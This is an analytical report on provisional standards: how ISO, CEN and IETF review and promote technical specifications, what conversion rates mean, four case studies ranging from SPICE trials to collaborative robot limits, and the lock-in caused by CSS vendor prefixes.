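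CEN's stricter cycle has an important exception. When CEN has taken over an ISO specification as its own, it does not carry out a separate review. If ISO confirms the specification, the European version is confirmed too. European users of such a document will therefore be on ISO's new timetable, even though a TS written by CEN itself comes up for review every three years. (Full European Standards have separate voting rules, and CEN's *Voting policy* distinguishes work requested under EU law from other work.)

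The changeover also leaves a gap of almost seven months, during which a TS due for review under the old rules may have to wait. According to *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (濱岡, 2026), a briefing by a Japanese member of the team that maintains the Directives, reviews already under way will continue but no new ones will start after 5 October 2026. The new system does not apply until the following May. Committees were still expecting detailed guidance when the briefing took place in July.

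### What the looser rule gains and risks

Suppose the battery committee publishes its heating test as a TS in 2027, after the new rules take effect. It could set the first date at 2032, confirm the text until 2044 and then confirm it again until 2056. Those two confirmations would keep the test unchanged for 29 years. Under the earlier JTC 1 recommendations, a committee would have reviewed it by 2030 and converted or withdrawn it by 2033. CEN would hold nine reviews over the same period.

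A longer first period is reasonable because evidence can be slow to arrive, and a review held too early may produce only a vote to continue the trial. A predictable period also makes users less likely to put off trying the specification, so the committee should get more evidence from the trial.

The committee can still act before the date if evidence arrives early. It may begin a revision at any time, and a revised TS needs only one eight-week ballot once the draft is ready. It may also amend one part of the text and leave the rest closed to comment. Under a new procedure for urgent questions, testing laboratories and certifiers can ask what a provision means, and the responsible group must normally answer within four weeks of accepting the question. The answer cannot change the requirements, but the committee must consider it at the next review. If several laboratories ask about the same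 step, the committee has evidence that users find it unclear.

The main loss is the three-year deadline that forced people to re-examine a provisional text. That review was meant to reconsider the situation that had led to the provisional text and, if possible, reach the agreement needed for a full standard. The 2026 edition has no equivalent for a TS. The review criteria are now whether the document is still relevant, fit for purpose and up to date, as for any established standard. The central office used to start a review itself if the committee did not. Now it tells national bodies each January which documents are due for review that year, and the committee is responsible for the rest of the process.

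If committee members can't agree on what should follow a PAS, it is withdrawn after six years, so those who want to keep its contents have a reason to compromise. A TS has no automatic withdrawal. Members who are content with it can leave it in place, and a minority of just over a third can block its conversion into a full standard. The longer the TS remains in place, the greater the risk of lock-in.

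A committee can use a TS to get around the limit on a PAS, because the rules require conversion into "another type of document", which does not have to be a full standard. With 17 votes out of 24, members could turn an expiring PAS into a TS and keep renewing it without ever getting the 75 percent approval that a full standard would need from the same members.

It is unclear how much practice will change, because the old six-year life for a TS was only a recommendation and the new figures are maximums. A committee can choose two years instead of five, and probably should in a field such as AI, where systems change considerably within months. It could also adopt CEN's requirement to record a reason whenever it renews a TS. This would take perhaps an hour of a meeting, and members would at least have to say what they had learned since the last time. CEN's own ballot could be more thorough.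 CEN asks national members whether they have adopted or modified the specification and whether their regulations refer to it, but not how well it has worked.

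## How many provisional texts become full standards?

Very few provisional texts become full standards at the IETF. Most of its Proposed Standards stay at that level for as long as anyone uses them, and the IETF has no deadline for promoting or withdrawing them. It publishes the status of every document, so outsiders can check how often it promotes them.

### The original three levels

The IETF numbers its documents in a series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). *Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) described three levels that a specification climbed: Proposed Standard, Draft Standard and Internet Standard. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which manages the IETF's technical work, had to approve each step.

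A Proposed Standard needed a generally stable design and significant community review, but it usually did not need a working implementation. The IESG could accept one with known technical gaps if it was useful and timely. Bradner therefore told implementers to treat these documents as immature and advised against relying on them where a disruption would do harm.

A Draft Standard needed enough successful experience in operation and at least two independent implementations, written from different code bases, that worked together. This interoperability requirement covered every option and feature, and any that two implementations did not share had to be removed. If the technology was patented, the implementers had to obtain their licenses separately.

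To become an Internet Standard, a specification needed significant use and a general belief that the protocol was valuable to the internet community. It had to spend at least six months at the first level and about four at the second, so it could in theory reach the top level within a year.

The rule on deleting features gave a protocol's authors a reason to act on what they learned. Suppose a file-transfer protocol has ten optional features, and after two years implementers have built only six. To get the protocol promoted, its authors would have to cut the other four, and the working group's implementation report would show that nobody had built them. If they never sought promotion, they would not have to remove the unused features.

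### The change to two levels

Most authors never tried to advance their provisional texts to full standards, or tried and failed. Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011), in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*, reported that the "vast majority" of standards-track documents began as Proposed Standards and never advanced. Very few had advanced in the previous decade.

Their document, which the IETF adopted as policy, merged the top two levels. A Proposed Standard can now become an Internet Standard if it meets four criteria:

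- At least two independent implementations work together, with widespread deployment and successful operation.
- The text has no reported errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones.
- The text has no unused features that make it much more complicated to implement.
- If the technology is patented, at least two implementers have separately obtained and used licenses.

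Authors no longer have to file a formal report on interoperability, because Housley and colleagues considered widespread use sufficient proof of it. The test for unused features is also looser. The 1996 rules required authors to remove an unproven feature, but it can now stay if it adds little complexity.

The 1996 rules also required an annual review of any document that remained below the top level for two years, but nobody carried out these reviews. Housley and colleagues said they had seen no ill effects from the lack of reviews, and they dropped the requirement.

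This is rather weak evidence that the reviews were unnecessary, because reviews are partly meant to find problems that nobody has noticed. The RFC Editor's *RFC Status Changes*, a list of documents whose status changed after publication, shows that the IETF retired about 40 Proposed Standards in March 2006 alone. Several concerned AppleTalk, an old Apple networking system. An unused specification probably does little damage by keeping its status, but readers could not have told from its label that it was obsolete.

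### Did more documents advance after 2011?

Promotion became somewhat more common but stayed rare. *Standards*, the IETF's list of documents in the Internet Standard series, had 129 entries in April 2026. The table groups them by the approximate date they joined the series. The oldest group includes TCP, a core internet protocol whose current text replaced an earlier one.

| Joined the series | Documents | Average per year |
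|---|---|---|
| Before October 1996 | About 57 | Not calculated |
| October 1996 to October 2011 | About 30 | 2.0 |
| October 2011 to April 2026 | About 42 | 2.9 |

These figures understate the change because some protocols need several documents. Eight of the 30 entries from the middle period describe SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. Counting each of the three largest document families in each period as one entry leaves about 17 entries before the reform and 33 after it, so the annual rate roughly doubled.

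It is unclear how much of this increase the reform caused. By 2011, the IETF had many old, widely used protocols that were good candidates for promotion under any rules. The list also leaves out Internet Standards that newer texts have replaced, which may lower the count for the earlier period.

The reform allowed the IESG to promote a document without publishing a new version, but the IESG did so only 15 times between October 2011 and early 2026. Nine of those documents moved directly from Proposed Standard to Internet Standard, and five came from the old middle level. The other was the IETF's text on ASCII, a character code in use since the 1960s, which became an Internet Standard in January 2015. The remaining 27 or so new Internet Standards were published as new RFCs, which gave their authors a chance to revise the text.

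Over the same period, the IETF moved 27 Proposed Standards to "Historic", its label for obsolete documents. That is three times as many as it promoted through the shortcut.

Calculating a conversion rate from these figures would also require the number of Proposed Standards published in each period. The IETF (2025) reported publishing 208 RFCs of all kinds in 2025. If even a third of them were Proposed Standards, about 70 documents a year would enter the first level while about three reached the top.

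### Why most protocols stay at the first level

The simplest explanation for why texts stay provisional is that promotion brings few benefits. *Characterization of Proposed Standards* (Kolkman, Bradner and Turner, 2014) acknowledged that most popular IETF protocols remained Proposed Standards. It said that the IETF had come to review these documents much more thoroughly than the 1996 rules implied, generally including a specific security review. The paper kept the label "Proposed Standard" but rewrote its official description.

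| | 1996 description | 2014 description |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Generally stable | Stable |
| Known technical gaps | The IESG may accept them | None, except in occasional documents that disclose them prominently |
| Experience of use | Usually not required | Usually not required |
| Advice to implementers | Treat as immature | Suitable for use on the internet |

Reviewers can find a contradiction in the text or a weak security design, but they may not foresee how a protocol will behave when millions of computers run it. The 2014 description therefore still allows the IETF to revise a Proposed Standard after people have used it at scale.

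Stricter review also makes a provisional level less useful. The average time from first draft to published RFC more than doubled between 2001 and 2020, to over three years. Authors who have spent three years satisfying reviewers, and whose protocol is already in products, have little reason to start another approval process for a different label.

Two other rules probably discourage promotion. A specification normally cannot depend on a standards-track document at a lower level, so authors may have to wait for somebody else to promote a protocol that theirs relies on. A new version of an Internet Standard also has to go through the same full process that a new specification does.

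As a result, an older version of a protocol can have a higher status than its successors. The mailing list post *Re: "Historic" is wrong* joked about having put off using HTTP, the protocol that delivers web pages, until version 1.1 became a full standard. The newer HTTP/2 and HTTP/3 were still only Proposed Standards. The post's serious complaint was that readers could not tell from the labels which version to use.

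The IETF is rewriting its process documents but will probably keep the two levels. The charter in the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* allows the working group to make only narrow updates. The June 2026 draft by Salz and Bradner combines the 1996, 2011 and 2014 rules and keeps the same four criteria for promotion. It also makes explicit that the IESG can promote a document with or without publishing a new RFC. According to *2026bis update* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), the plan in July still included another draft, another call for comments from the working group and a review by the responsible area director, who is a member of the IESG.

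### How to calculate a rate for ISO

The IETF's record is a poor guide to how many provisional texts become full standards at ISO, IEC, CEN or BSI, because these bodies set review or expiry dates and do not require a record of use for a full standard.

ISO publishes its catalogue as open data, so a researcher could calculate how often a Technical Specification (TS) becomes an International Standard. The researcher could take every TS that ISO published in one year, say 2012, and check whether, ten years later, the committee had converted it into an International Standard, replaced it with a new edition of the TS, confirmed it unchanged or withdrawn it without a successor. The conversion rate would be the share of the original TSs that had become International Standards.

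Researchers should measure the conversion rate among documents published in the same year, not among those in the current catalogue, because documents that stay provisional for a long time accumulate there. Suppose ISO publishes 100 TSs every year, and committees convert half of them after three years and withdraw the other half after twelve. After twelve years, the catalogue will hold 150 documents that are going to be converted (50 a year for three years) and 600 that are not (50 a year for twelve years). A researcher who followed the documents in the catalogue on a given day would find a conversion rate of 20 percent, when the true rate is 50 percent.

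Working backwards from successful standards would produce the opposite error. A researcher who collected full standards that began as TSs would always find a conversion rate of 100 percent.

Some conversions would also be hard to recognize, because a committee may give the full standard a new number, split a TS into several parts, or merge it with another document. The researcher would need to read at least a sample of the later texts to see whether they covered the same subject. A PAS that became a TS should have its own category, since it changed type without becoming a full standard.

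The same method would work for CEN Workshop Agreements and BSI PASs if their catalogues record withdrawn documents and their successors. A low rate would be less surprising for these documents, because they usually come from outside the regular technical committees. The people who wrote them may have dispersed after publication, leaving nobody responsible for producing a full standard.

### Why conversion is a weak measure of success

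A specification can dominate an industry without ever becoming a full standard. ISO/TS 16949 set quality-management requirements for carmakers' parts suppliers, building on ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. The specification was nominally voluntary, but carmakers required their suppliers to be certified to it, so suppliers that ignored it risked losing customers, and many companies around the world were certified. It never became an ISO International Standard, and in 2016 the International Automotive Task Force, a group of carmakers and trade associations, replaced it with its own standard, IATF 16949.

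ISO/TS 16949 would count as a failure in a conversion study, but it was very widely adopted, and the car industry went on to use a successor. Its wide adoption does not show that it improved the quality of cars, because suppliers had a strong commercial reason to comply whether or not the requirements worked.

The IETF has similar cases. TLS 1.0, which encrypted web connections, was published as a Proposed Standard in 1999 and stayed at that level until the IETF retired it in January 2021. TLS 1.3, a later version, is not in the Internet Standard series either. The series does include simpler protocols, such as the Quote of the Day Protocol, which sends a short message to anyone who connects.

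The result can also depend on whether a researcher counts documents or subjects. In January 2023, the IETF retired the first version of the Internet Key Exchange protocol, which computers use to set up encrypted connections, without having promoted it. The second version is an Internet Standard. A researcher counting documents would record one failure and one success, while one counting subjects would record a single success.

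Conversion is a particularly poor measure of learning at the IETF. Under its rules, a document should undergo only minor revisions when it moves up. If the authors revise it significantly after gaining experience with it, the IESG may require them to gather more experience at the current level first. A protocol can therefore remain provisional for longer because its users discovered serious flaws.

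The requirement for widespread deployment also means that the IETF usually promotes a protocol after it has become hard to change. One of the four criteria is that new implementations can work with those already deployed, which is important to users. But a text can meet this criterion by accurately describing an established design, even if people now know of a better one.

Each outcome in a conversion study could therefore result from learning or from something less encouraging:

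| Outcome | Encouraging explanation | Discouraging explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Converted | Users tested the text, and the committee corrected it | Too many products depended on the text to change it |
| Revised but still provisional | Evidence from use led to a better text | Members reopened an old dispute |
| Renewed unchanged | The text works well | Members cannot agree on a replacement |
| Withdrawn | A trial showed that the idea was not worth pursuing | Nobody tried it |

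To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to look at how people used each document. A study published by the RFC Editor did some of this for a sample of RFCs. It counted citations and asked the RFCs' authors whether anyone had implemented the technology and used it on the internet. Authors may overstate how much their own work is used, and a much-cited protocol may have few users. But the answers can at least distinguish a Proposed Standard that runs on millions of computers from one that nobody implemented.

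## When did early publication improve the standard that followed?

A conversion rate doesn't measure whether starting as a provisional text made a full standard better, so this section examines four cases: software process assessment, driver assistance in cars, robots that work beside people, and the carbon footprints of products. In each case, the later text differed substantially from the earlier one. The test for learning is whether changes can be traced to evidence from use. Only some of the changes in the software case meet that test, and only the software project organized a trial.

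### Software process assessment

In the early 1990s, large buyers of software wanted to judge suppliers before signing a contract. One way to do this was process assessment, in which trained assessors interview a supplier's staff, read project documents and rate how well the supplier carries out tasks such as design and testing. Several rival assessment methods existed, and in January 1993 ISO and IEC approved work on a common standard, ISO/IEC 15504.

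That June, the committee in charge set up the SPICE (Software Process Improvement and Capability Determination) Project to write the first drafts. According to the preamble of the project's *Software Process Assessment*, it also had a mandate to run user trials. The results were to be the basis for revising the text before it became a full standard. El Emam and Jung (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the ISO/IEC 15504 Assessment Model*, call this effort unique among software engineering standards. The trials were partly a response to critics who had complained that such standards rested on anecdote and expert opinion.

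The organizers planned three phases. Phase 1 tested the first drafts in 1995, and phase 2 tested a revised draft from September 1996 to June 1998. ISO and IEC published the text in 1998 as a "type 2" Technical Report, a category they later replaced with the Technical Specification. Unlike today's Technical Reports, a type 2 report could contain requirements. *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes a type 2 report as a standard under trial, due for revision within two or three years. *Critical Design Decisions in the Development of the Standard for Process Assessment* (Rout, 2013) dates the first part of the full standard to October 2003, about five years after the report was published.

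In the draft used for phase 2, an assessor rated each process on up to nine attributes, such as whether it achieved its purpose and whether managers planned and tracked the work. The assessor rated each attribute as fully, largely, partially or not achieved, then converted the ratings into a capability level from 0 to 5. To reach level 2, for example, a process had to achieve its purpose fully, and the supplier's management of the work and of its products each had to be rated at least "largely achieved".

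The drafters did not know whether two assessors would give the same ratings, or whether suppliers with higher scores did better work.

Phase 1 collected questionnaires from 35 assessments, 20 in Europe, 14 in the Pacific Rim and one in Canada. El Emam and Goldenson report in *Description and Evaluation of the SPICE Phase One Trials Assessments* that 85 percent of experienced assessors considered the method at least somewhat better than others they knew. But well over 30 percent of the managers who had sponsored the assessments said the results identified problems that were not really problems, and a similar share said the assessors had missed real ones.

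The organizers sent the phase 1 report to every national body before an important ballot on the draft, and at least two bodies referred to it in their comments. Two is not many, but any written link between trial results and a vote is rare. Goldenson and El Emam add that the project took the results into account when revising the documents.

#### Did assessors agree with each other?

To measure agreement, the researchers had two assessors attend the same interviews and read the same documents, then rate the processes separately. They used a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

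κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors agree on 80 percent of ratings and would agree on 50 percent by luck, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

*Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, by El Emam, Briand and Smith, reports a 1996 test of the first draft at a British aircraft manufacturer. Assessors worked in pairs, one from inside the company and one from outside, and rated 15 processes. Their agreement fell below the researchers' minimum on six processes, and in three of those the cause was a consistent bias by either the internal or the external assessor. Such bias mattered because a lone assessor had carried out three of the 35 assessments in phase 1.

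The results for the second draft look much better. Simon and colleagues studied two assessments at Sanofi, a French drug company, in which two assessors rated 40 examples of processes in use. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 for the five attributes they tested, and was 0.70 for the overall capability level. (They used a version of kappa that treats near misses as less serious.)

The trials show that trained assessors could often agree, but not that the revision made them more consistent, because the two studies are not a fair comparison. Both assessors at Sanofi came from outside the company, which removed one source of bias. The studies also used different versions of kappa and grouped the ratings differently. Simon and colleagues cite another study of the first draft that, like theirs, grouped the ratings by capability, and it had already found generally high agreement.

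#### What did assessors find difficult?

In phase 2, organizers collected data from 70 assessments, and El Emam and Jung analyzed the 57 that used the draft's example model. After each assessment, its lead assessor filled in a questionnaire; 40 people served in that role. The developers and early users had agreed that a feature needed attention if fewer than 80 percent of responses about it were favorable.

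The clearest problem was the boundary between "largely" and "partially" achieved. Only 56 percent of responses were favorable, and in the other 44 percent the assessor had found the distinction difficult more often than not. With 57 responses, the 90 percent confidence interval is

0.561 ± 1.645 × √(0.561 × 0.439 / 57) = 0.561 ± 0.108

or about 45 to 67 percent. Even the top of that range is well below 80, so the poor result was unlikely to be an accident of the sample. Assessors were also less confident about the two highest capability levels. About 70 to 74 percent of responses on those levels were favorable, compared with at least 93 percent on the lower ones, but the samples were too small to rule out a true figure of 80.

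The volunteers in phase 2 were early adopters, who may have wanted the standard to succeed. Only one of the 57 assessments took place in the United States, where interested companies mostly used a rival model. El Emam and Jung point out that participants tended to be quite critical, so it is hard to say which way the sample was biased.

#### What changed?

Rout describes the main design changes over 20 years and gives reasons for many of them. The last column of the table is a judgment about how closely each decision was tied to use.

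| Decision | Main reason | Link to use |
|---|---|---|
| Define processes by purpose and outcome | The first draft clashed with an existing standard, ISO/IEC 12207 | Weak |
| Rate two attributes at each level from 2 to 5, replacing uneven sets of practices | The first draft required a very large number of ratings | Plausible |
| Rate a process across the whole assessment, not project by project | It was difficult to identify separate examples of a process consistently | Fairly strong |
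| Extend the scope beyond software | The committee's own scope grew, and other fields had begun using the method | Partial |
| Keep the four-point rating scale | Merging ratings did not generally improve agreement in the Sanofi study | A tested decision not to change |

Rout says that the trials supported many of the decisions, but does not match each decision to a particular finding. Rout was also not a detached observer, because Rout's employer, Griffith University, coordinated the trials in one of the five regions.

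Evidence from use can lead to a change without settling the question. The change most clearly linked to such evidence did not last. In phase 2, the lead assessor found it meaningful to rate each example of a process separately in 98 percent of assessments, but the committee dropped the practice because the examples were hard to identify consistently. It later brought back the identification of separate examples when it added a method for rating the maturity of whole organizations, which needed greater rigor.

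A trial can also be worth running because it prevents a change that would not have helped. Assessors had trouble with the middle of the four-point scale, which suggested merging "largely" and "partially". When Simon and colleagues recalculated agreement with the two combined, kappa fell for four of the five attributes and rose only from 0.60 to 0.64 for the other. The committee still used the four-point scale in 2013, so comparing the early text with the later one would not reveal this benefit.

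The trials also compared capability scores with reports of how projects had performed. *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability* (El Emam and Birk, 1999) found that in organizations with more than 50 IT staff, a better-rated design process was associated with better results on five of six measures, including budgets, schedules and customer satisfaction. In smaller organizations, it was associated with better results only on schedules. These are correlations, and well-run companies may both score highly and finish on time for other reasons. Still, few committees have even this much evidence on whether following their standard is associated with better results.

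Both phases tested drafts before ISO and IEC formally published the Technical Report, so the case is better evidence for organized trials than for provisional publication. The trials also took many people. About 50 people around the world collaborated on the research, and phase 2 had 26 local coordinators, who checked assessors' qualifications and chased missing questionnaires.

### Driver-assistance functions

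A car can be dangerous even when nothing in it has broken. A camera system might misidentify a white lorry as sky, or a driver might stop watching the road because the car seems to be steering itself. ISO 26262, the established standard for vehicle electronics, deals with faults, so it did not cover these hazards. In January 2019, ISO published a PAS to fill the gap, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which gave guidance on designing and testing systems to reduce the risks from a function's limitations and from foreseeable misuse.

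It was unclear how a manufacturer could show that it had found enough of the situations in which a system might fail. Engineers can test a braking system only in situations they have thought of, such as fog.

ISO replaced the PAS with a full standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022, after about three and a half years. According to the foreword (ISO, 2022), the committee extended the scope to all levels of driving automation and expanded the text to clarify it and add guidance. The 2019 document had concentrated on emergency functions and on levels 1 and 2, at which the driver must keep supervising the car. The new standard covers levels 1 to 5, according to BSI. At level 5, the car drives itself everywhere and no human needs to be ready to take over.

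The most important difference between the two texts is the change in scope, which probably did not come from using the first text. Experience with a braking system that supports an attentive driver is of limited use in working out how to prove that a driverless car is safe. The committee had reason enough to extend the standard because manufacturers were developing more automated cars and needed guidance for them.

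The committee is also unlikely to have learned from how cars performed on the road. A new car usually takes several years to develop, so few models designed under the 2019 text can have been in use for long when the committee was drafting its replacement. Engineers could have reported that a clause was confusing or a method impractical, and such reports may explain some of the rewriting, but they don't show whether the document prevents crashes.

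The full standard also covers activities after a vehicle goes on sale, whereas ISO's summary of the PAS mentions only design, verification and validation. Whatever prompted this addition, it is useful because monitoring cars on the road can reveal situations that the designers missed. ISO already lists the 2022 standard as due for revision, and has since published another PAS, ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles.

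### Robots working beside people

Factories traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences. By the 2010s, manufacturers were selling lighter robots that could share a workspace with people, which raised the question of how hard a robot could safely touch someone. In February 2016, ISO published a Technical Specification on this question, ISO/TS 15066, to supplement ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2016).

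The specification set separate limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. If a robot traps a person against a fixed object, for example, the force on the chest may not exceed 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and the pressure on the breastbone may not exceed 120 newtons per square centimeter. A robot may therefore push with the full 140 newtons through a flat surface of 2 square centimeters, which produces a pressure of 70, but not through a corner of 1 square centimeter, which produces 140. Both limits double for a brief impact after which the person can move away.

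The pressure limits came from a laboratory study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The force limits came from a review of earlier research on injuries.

The pain measurements were good evidence of a kind that most new standards lack, but the researchers made them before ISO published the specification and did not need anyone to use a provisional text to do so. The experiment also could not show how often robots operating within the limits would injure workers in real factories.

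The specification's contents became part of a full standard in 2025. ISO incorporated them into ISO 10218-2, the part of the robot standard for companies that install robots and build them into production lines. For InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a supplier's guide, the main effect was to make the contact limits part of the core standard. Several other things changed in the same revision:

- IBF Solutions, a safety consultancy, lists three types of collaboration in the new standard: guiding the robot by hand, slowing or stopping it as a person approaches, and limiting its power and force. The 2016 specification had also counted a fourth, in which the robot simply stops while a person is in its workspace.
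- The US version replaces the word "cobot" with "collaborative application", as van der Hoeven (2025), in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, reports.
- The revision also brings in guidance on loading machines by hand and on the tools at the end of a robot's arm, which had previously been in separate technical reports, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*.

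Of the changes, the new vocabulary is the most likely to reflect experience. A robot arm with limited force may be safe when it carries a sponge and dangerous when it carries a knife, so calling the arm itself a safe "cobot" is misleading. Installers had nine years to notice this. But a committee could also have worked it out without that experience, and the announcement attributes the new term only to how human-robot interaction is evolving.

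At least one other change did not respond to a known problem. The 2025 edition spells out a requirement for the first time, although leaving it out had never been known to cause manufacturers trouble, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The benefit was that buyers could compare products against the same explicit baseline.

The Robot Report says the revision took nearly eight years, so work on it began around 2017. Installers had used the specification for little more than a year by then, so their experience probably did not prompt the revision, though it may well have influenced the later drafts. To show that influence, the committee would need to publish evidence such as a count of injuries at installations that met the limits, and identify the clauses it changed as a result.

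### Product carbon footprints

A product's carbon footprint is the total greenhouse gas released in making, using and disposing of it. Two honest analysts can report different footprints for the same product if they count differently. Suppose a dairy farm emits 1,000 tonnes a year and sells both milk and beef, with milk making up 85 percent of the revenue and 97 percent of the weight. Dividing the emissions by revenue assigns 850 tonnes to milk, while dividing them by weight assigns it 970.

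BSI published PAS 2050, an early general method for calculating products' greenhouse gas emissions, in 2008. The Carbon Trust, which advises companies on emissions, and the UK environment department sponsored it. BSI's 2011 revision was closer to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's product standard, published the same year, and allowed supplementary rules for particular industries. The industry rules may well reflect users' difficulties in applying one method to products as different as tomatoes and shoes. The closer match with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol looks more like ordinary coordination between two groups writing about the same subject.

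ISO was meanwhile working on an international standard, but the national bodies could not agree on it. Pro Carton (2013), an association of carton makers, says ISO/TS 14067 was meant to be a full standard and became a Technical Specification after years of discussion. According to the trade magazine Digital Printer, many countries voted the standard down because they feared importers could use it to shut out their products. These accounts come from the printing and packaging trades rather than from ISO, but they agree that ISO first tried and failed to produce a full standard.

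The disagreement was therefore at least partly about trade, and a trial could not have settled it. More data on cartons would not have reassured an exporter who expected foreign supermarkets to reject goods with a high number on the label.

People used the specification and had a chance to comment on it. Pro Carton compared it with the method used for the industry's published figure of 915 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of cartons. Slovakia's standards office issued CEN's *Greenhouse gases* (2014), the European version, as a preliminary standard for verification and asked for comments by June 2016. A draft of the full standard, ISO 14067, was available by August 2017, according to ISO (2013), and the standard replaced the specification in August 2018.

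The titles of the two documents suggest what made agreement possible. ISO's *Greenhouse gases — Carbon footprint of products* (2013) was subtitled "Requirements and guidelines for quantification and communication". The 2018 standard covers only quantification, because ISO had moved the rules on communicating footprints to a separate document, ISO 14026. Exporters were probably most worried about how companies advertise their footprints. If so, the committee won exporters' support partly by narrowing the standard, and evidence about how well the calculations worked may have mattered little.

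Early publication could still have been valuable. Companies had a common method during the five years it took to reach agreement, and countries could see whether their fears about trade came true. If exporters stopped objecting because no one had used the specification against them, they would have learned from its early publication. Confirming this would require knowing why the countries changed their votes.

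### Did early publication cause the improvements?

The evidence is far stronger for software assessment than for the other three cases.

| Case | Provisional text | Later text | Evidence available | Can changes be traced to use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software assessment | Drafts from 1995, Technical Report in 1998 | Full standard from 2003 | 105 trial assessments in two phases | Some can |
| Driver assistance | PAS in 2019 | Full standard in 2022 | ISO's list of changes | Unclear, and unlikely for the wider scope |
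| Collaborative robots | TS in 2016 | Part of a full standard in 2025 | A pain study done before publication | Unclear |
| Carbon footprints | PAS in 2008, TS in 2013 | Revised PAS in 2011, full standard in 2018 | Company calculations and invited comments | Unclear, with negotiation a likely cause |

Only the software trials directly measured how well people could apply the text. In the other cases, the later document might have improved just as much without early publication. A committee that works on a draft for another three to nine years will usually find some mistakes by rereading it. In that time, researchers also publish new findings, and companies develop products that need new rules.

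The choice of cases adds to the problem, because all four ended in a full standard. El Emam and Birk warn that case studies of process improvement mostly describe successes, since organizations that failed to improve rarely publicize it. Published accounts of provisional specifications probably have the same bias, because a committee that learned nothing from its specification, or whose specification put users off the subject, has little reason to write a retrospective.

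A fair comparison would need similar drafts that were not published early. If ISO had many drafts ready for provisional publication, it could publish a random half and give the rest the same time and money to develop in private. After six years, independent testers could apply the resulting texts without knowing which had been public. They might measure how often two assessors agreed, or how widely analysts' footprint estimates for the same product varied. The comparison would have to include projects that had collapsed.

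An experiment comparing private drafts with public ones would have to be large. If 50 percent of the private drafts and 70 percent of the public ones eventually passed a fixed test of quality, ISO would need about 93 drafts in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. ISO would probably not agree to hold back 93 documents that industries had asked for.

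A committee could run a much smaller test of whether its own text had improved by giving the same assessors the old and new versions in random order and having them rate comparable cases with each. The SPICE researchers could have used this design to find out whether the revised draft made ratings more consistent. The test would not show whether early publication had caused any improvement.

The committee could learn what prompted its revisions by asking everyone who comments on a provisional text whether the comment came from using it, from research or simply from reading it. It could then report in the next version how many changes came from each source. This would take little work, and readers could see whether the revision drew on experience of using the text.

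Even a change that clearly came from use might not have required publication. The SPICE assessors needed a draft they could apply, but the project could have given it to them privately. Publication is hardest to replace when the problem is rare or appears only in unusual conditions, because a committee then needs evidence from far more users than it could recruit for a trial. A dangerous traffic situation that no engineer has thought of is one example. In these cases, a mistake in the provisional text can also do the most harm before anyone discovers it.

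## When did products get stuck with an early draft, and how was that later prevented?

Publishing a draft widely can also leave companies dependent on it, as browser makers found around 2012 with experimental features for styling web pages. Engineers have since used several technical methods to retire early versions, and some of these methods don't require a committee's agreement.

### Browser prefixes

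Designers control the look of a web page with a language called CSS, which a working group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains. Each browser has an engine that interprets CSS. In 2012, Apple's Safari and Google's Chrome both used the WebKit engine, while Firefox, Opera and Internet Explorer each had their own.

Browser makers were supposed to put their own label in front of the name of any feature they added before the working group had finished it. To rotate a box, a designer wrote -webkit-transform for Safari and Chrome, -moz-transform for Firefox, -o-transform for Opera and -ms-transform for Internet Explorer. Once the specification reached a late stage called Candidate Recommendation, browser makers could use the plain name, transform. Until then the working group could change the design, in theory without breaking pages that used the final name.

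Sivonen describes this failure in *Vendor Prefixes Are Hurting the Web*. One browser maker released a feature and promoted it with demonstrations. A designer built a site using the names available at the time, then moved on to other work. Rival browser makers later added the same feature under their own prefixes, but it did not work for their users on the old site because the site did not use those names.

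Careful designers contributed to the problem too. Some avoided the unprefixed name so they wouldn't interfere with the future standard, and left behind pages that worked in only one browser engine. Others added the unprefixed name in advance, as well-known experts and some browser makers advised. Their pages then depended on that name before the working group had settled what it should do, which prefixes were meant to prevent.

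The problem was worst on phones, because the iPhone, Android and BlackBerry all used WebKit. In Meyer's interview *The Vendor Prefix Predicament*, Tantek Çelik of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said that many mobile sites relied mainly on names with the -webkit- prefix. Some also checked which browser a visitor had and sent a much simpler page to browsers that didn't use WebKit. Visitors who saw a worse page blamed their browser.

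Mozilla's planning page *Platform/Layout/CSS Compatibility* (5 February 2012) compared the position of WebKit's rivals to a prisoner's dilemma. If they all refused to support WebKit's names, designers would have more reason to write for every browser. But the first rival to support them would display more sites properly and could gain users.

Çelik raised the matter with the CSS working group that month. CSS-Tricks reported that when the group discussed how many -webkit- features Mozilla should support, Mozilla answered, "Zero is not an option for us". In *Vendor prefixes about to go south*, Sharp (2012) at first understood that the group might write the prefix into its specifications. Peter Linss of the working group corrected this, saying that no specification would ever contain a vendor prefix. Mozilla had asked for the group's consent to support the prefixed names.

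Opera and Microsoft announced similar plans, and by late April Opera was going ahead, according to a news report Mozilla listed. In Conffab's *The Origin Trials*, a speaker recalls that Firefox 49, released in 2016, added a set of WebKit properties. Another standards group, WHATWG, now publishes a Compatibility Standard that specifies -webkit- names for all browsers. By 2018, browser makers had moved new experiments behind settings that users had to switch on, and SelenIT (2018), commenting on a CSS proposal, called prefixes mostly a "legacy compatibility issue".

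Çelik said that Mozilla had data on mobile sites and would support only the names the data justified, but he did not say how many sites were affected. The rivals' behavior is probably better evidence, because companies do not usually build a competitor's name into their own product unless many sites depend on it.

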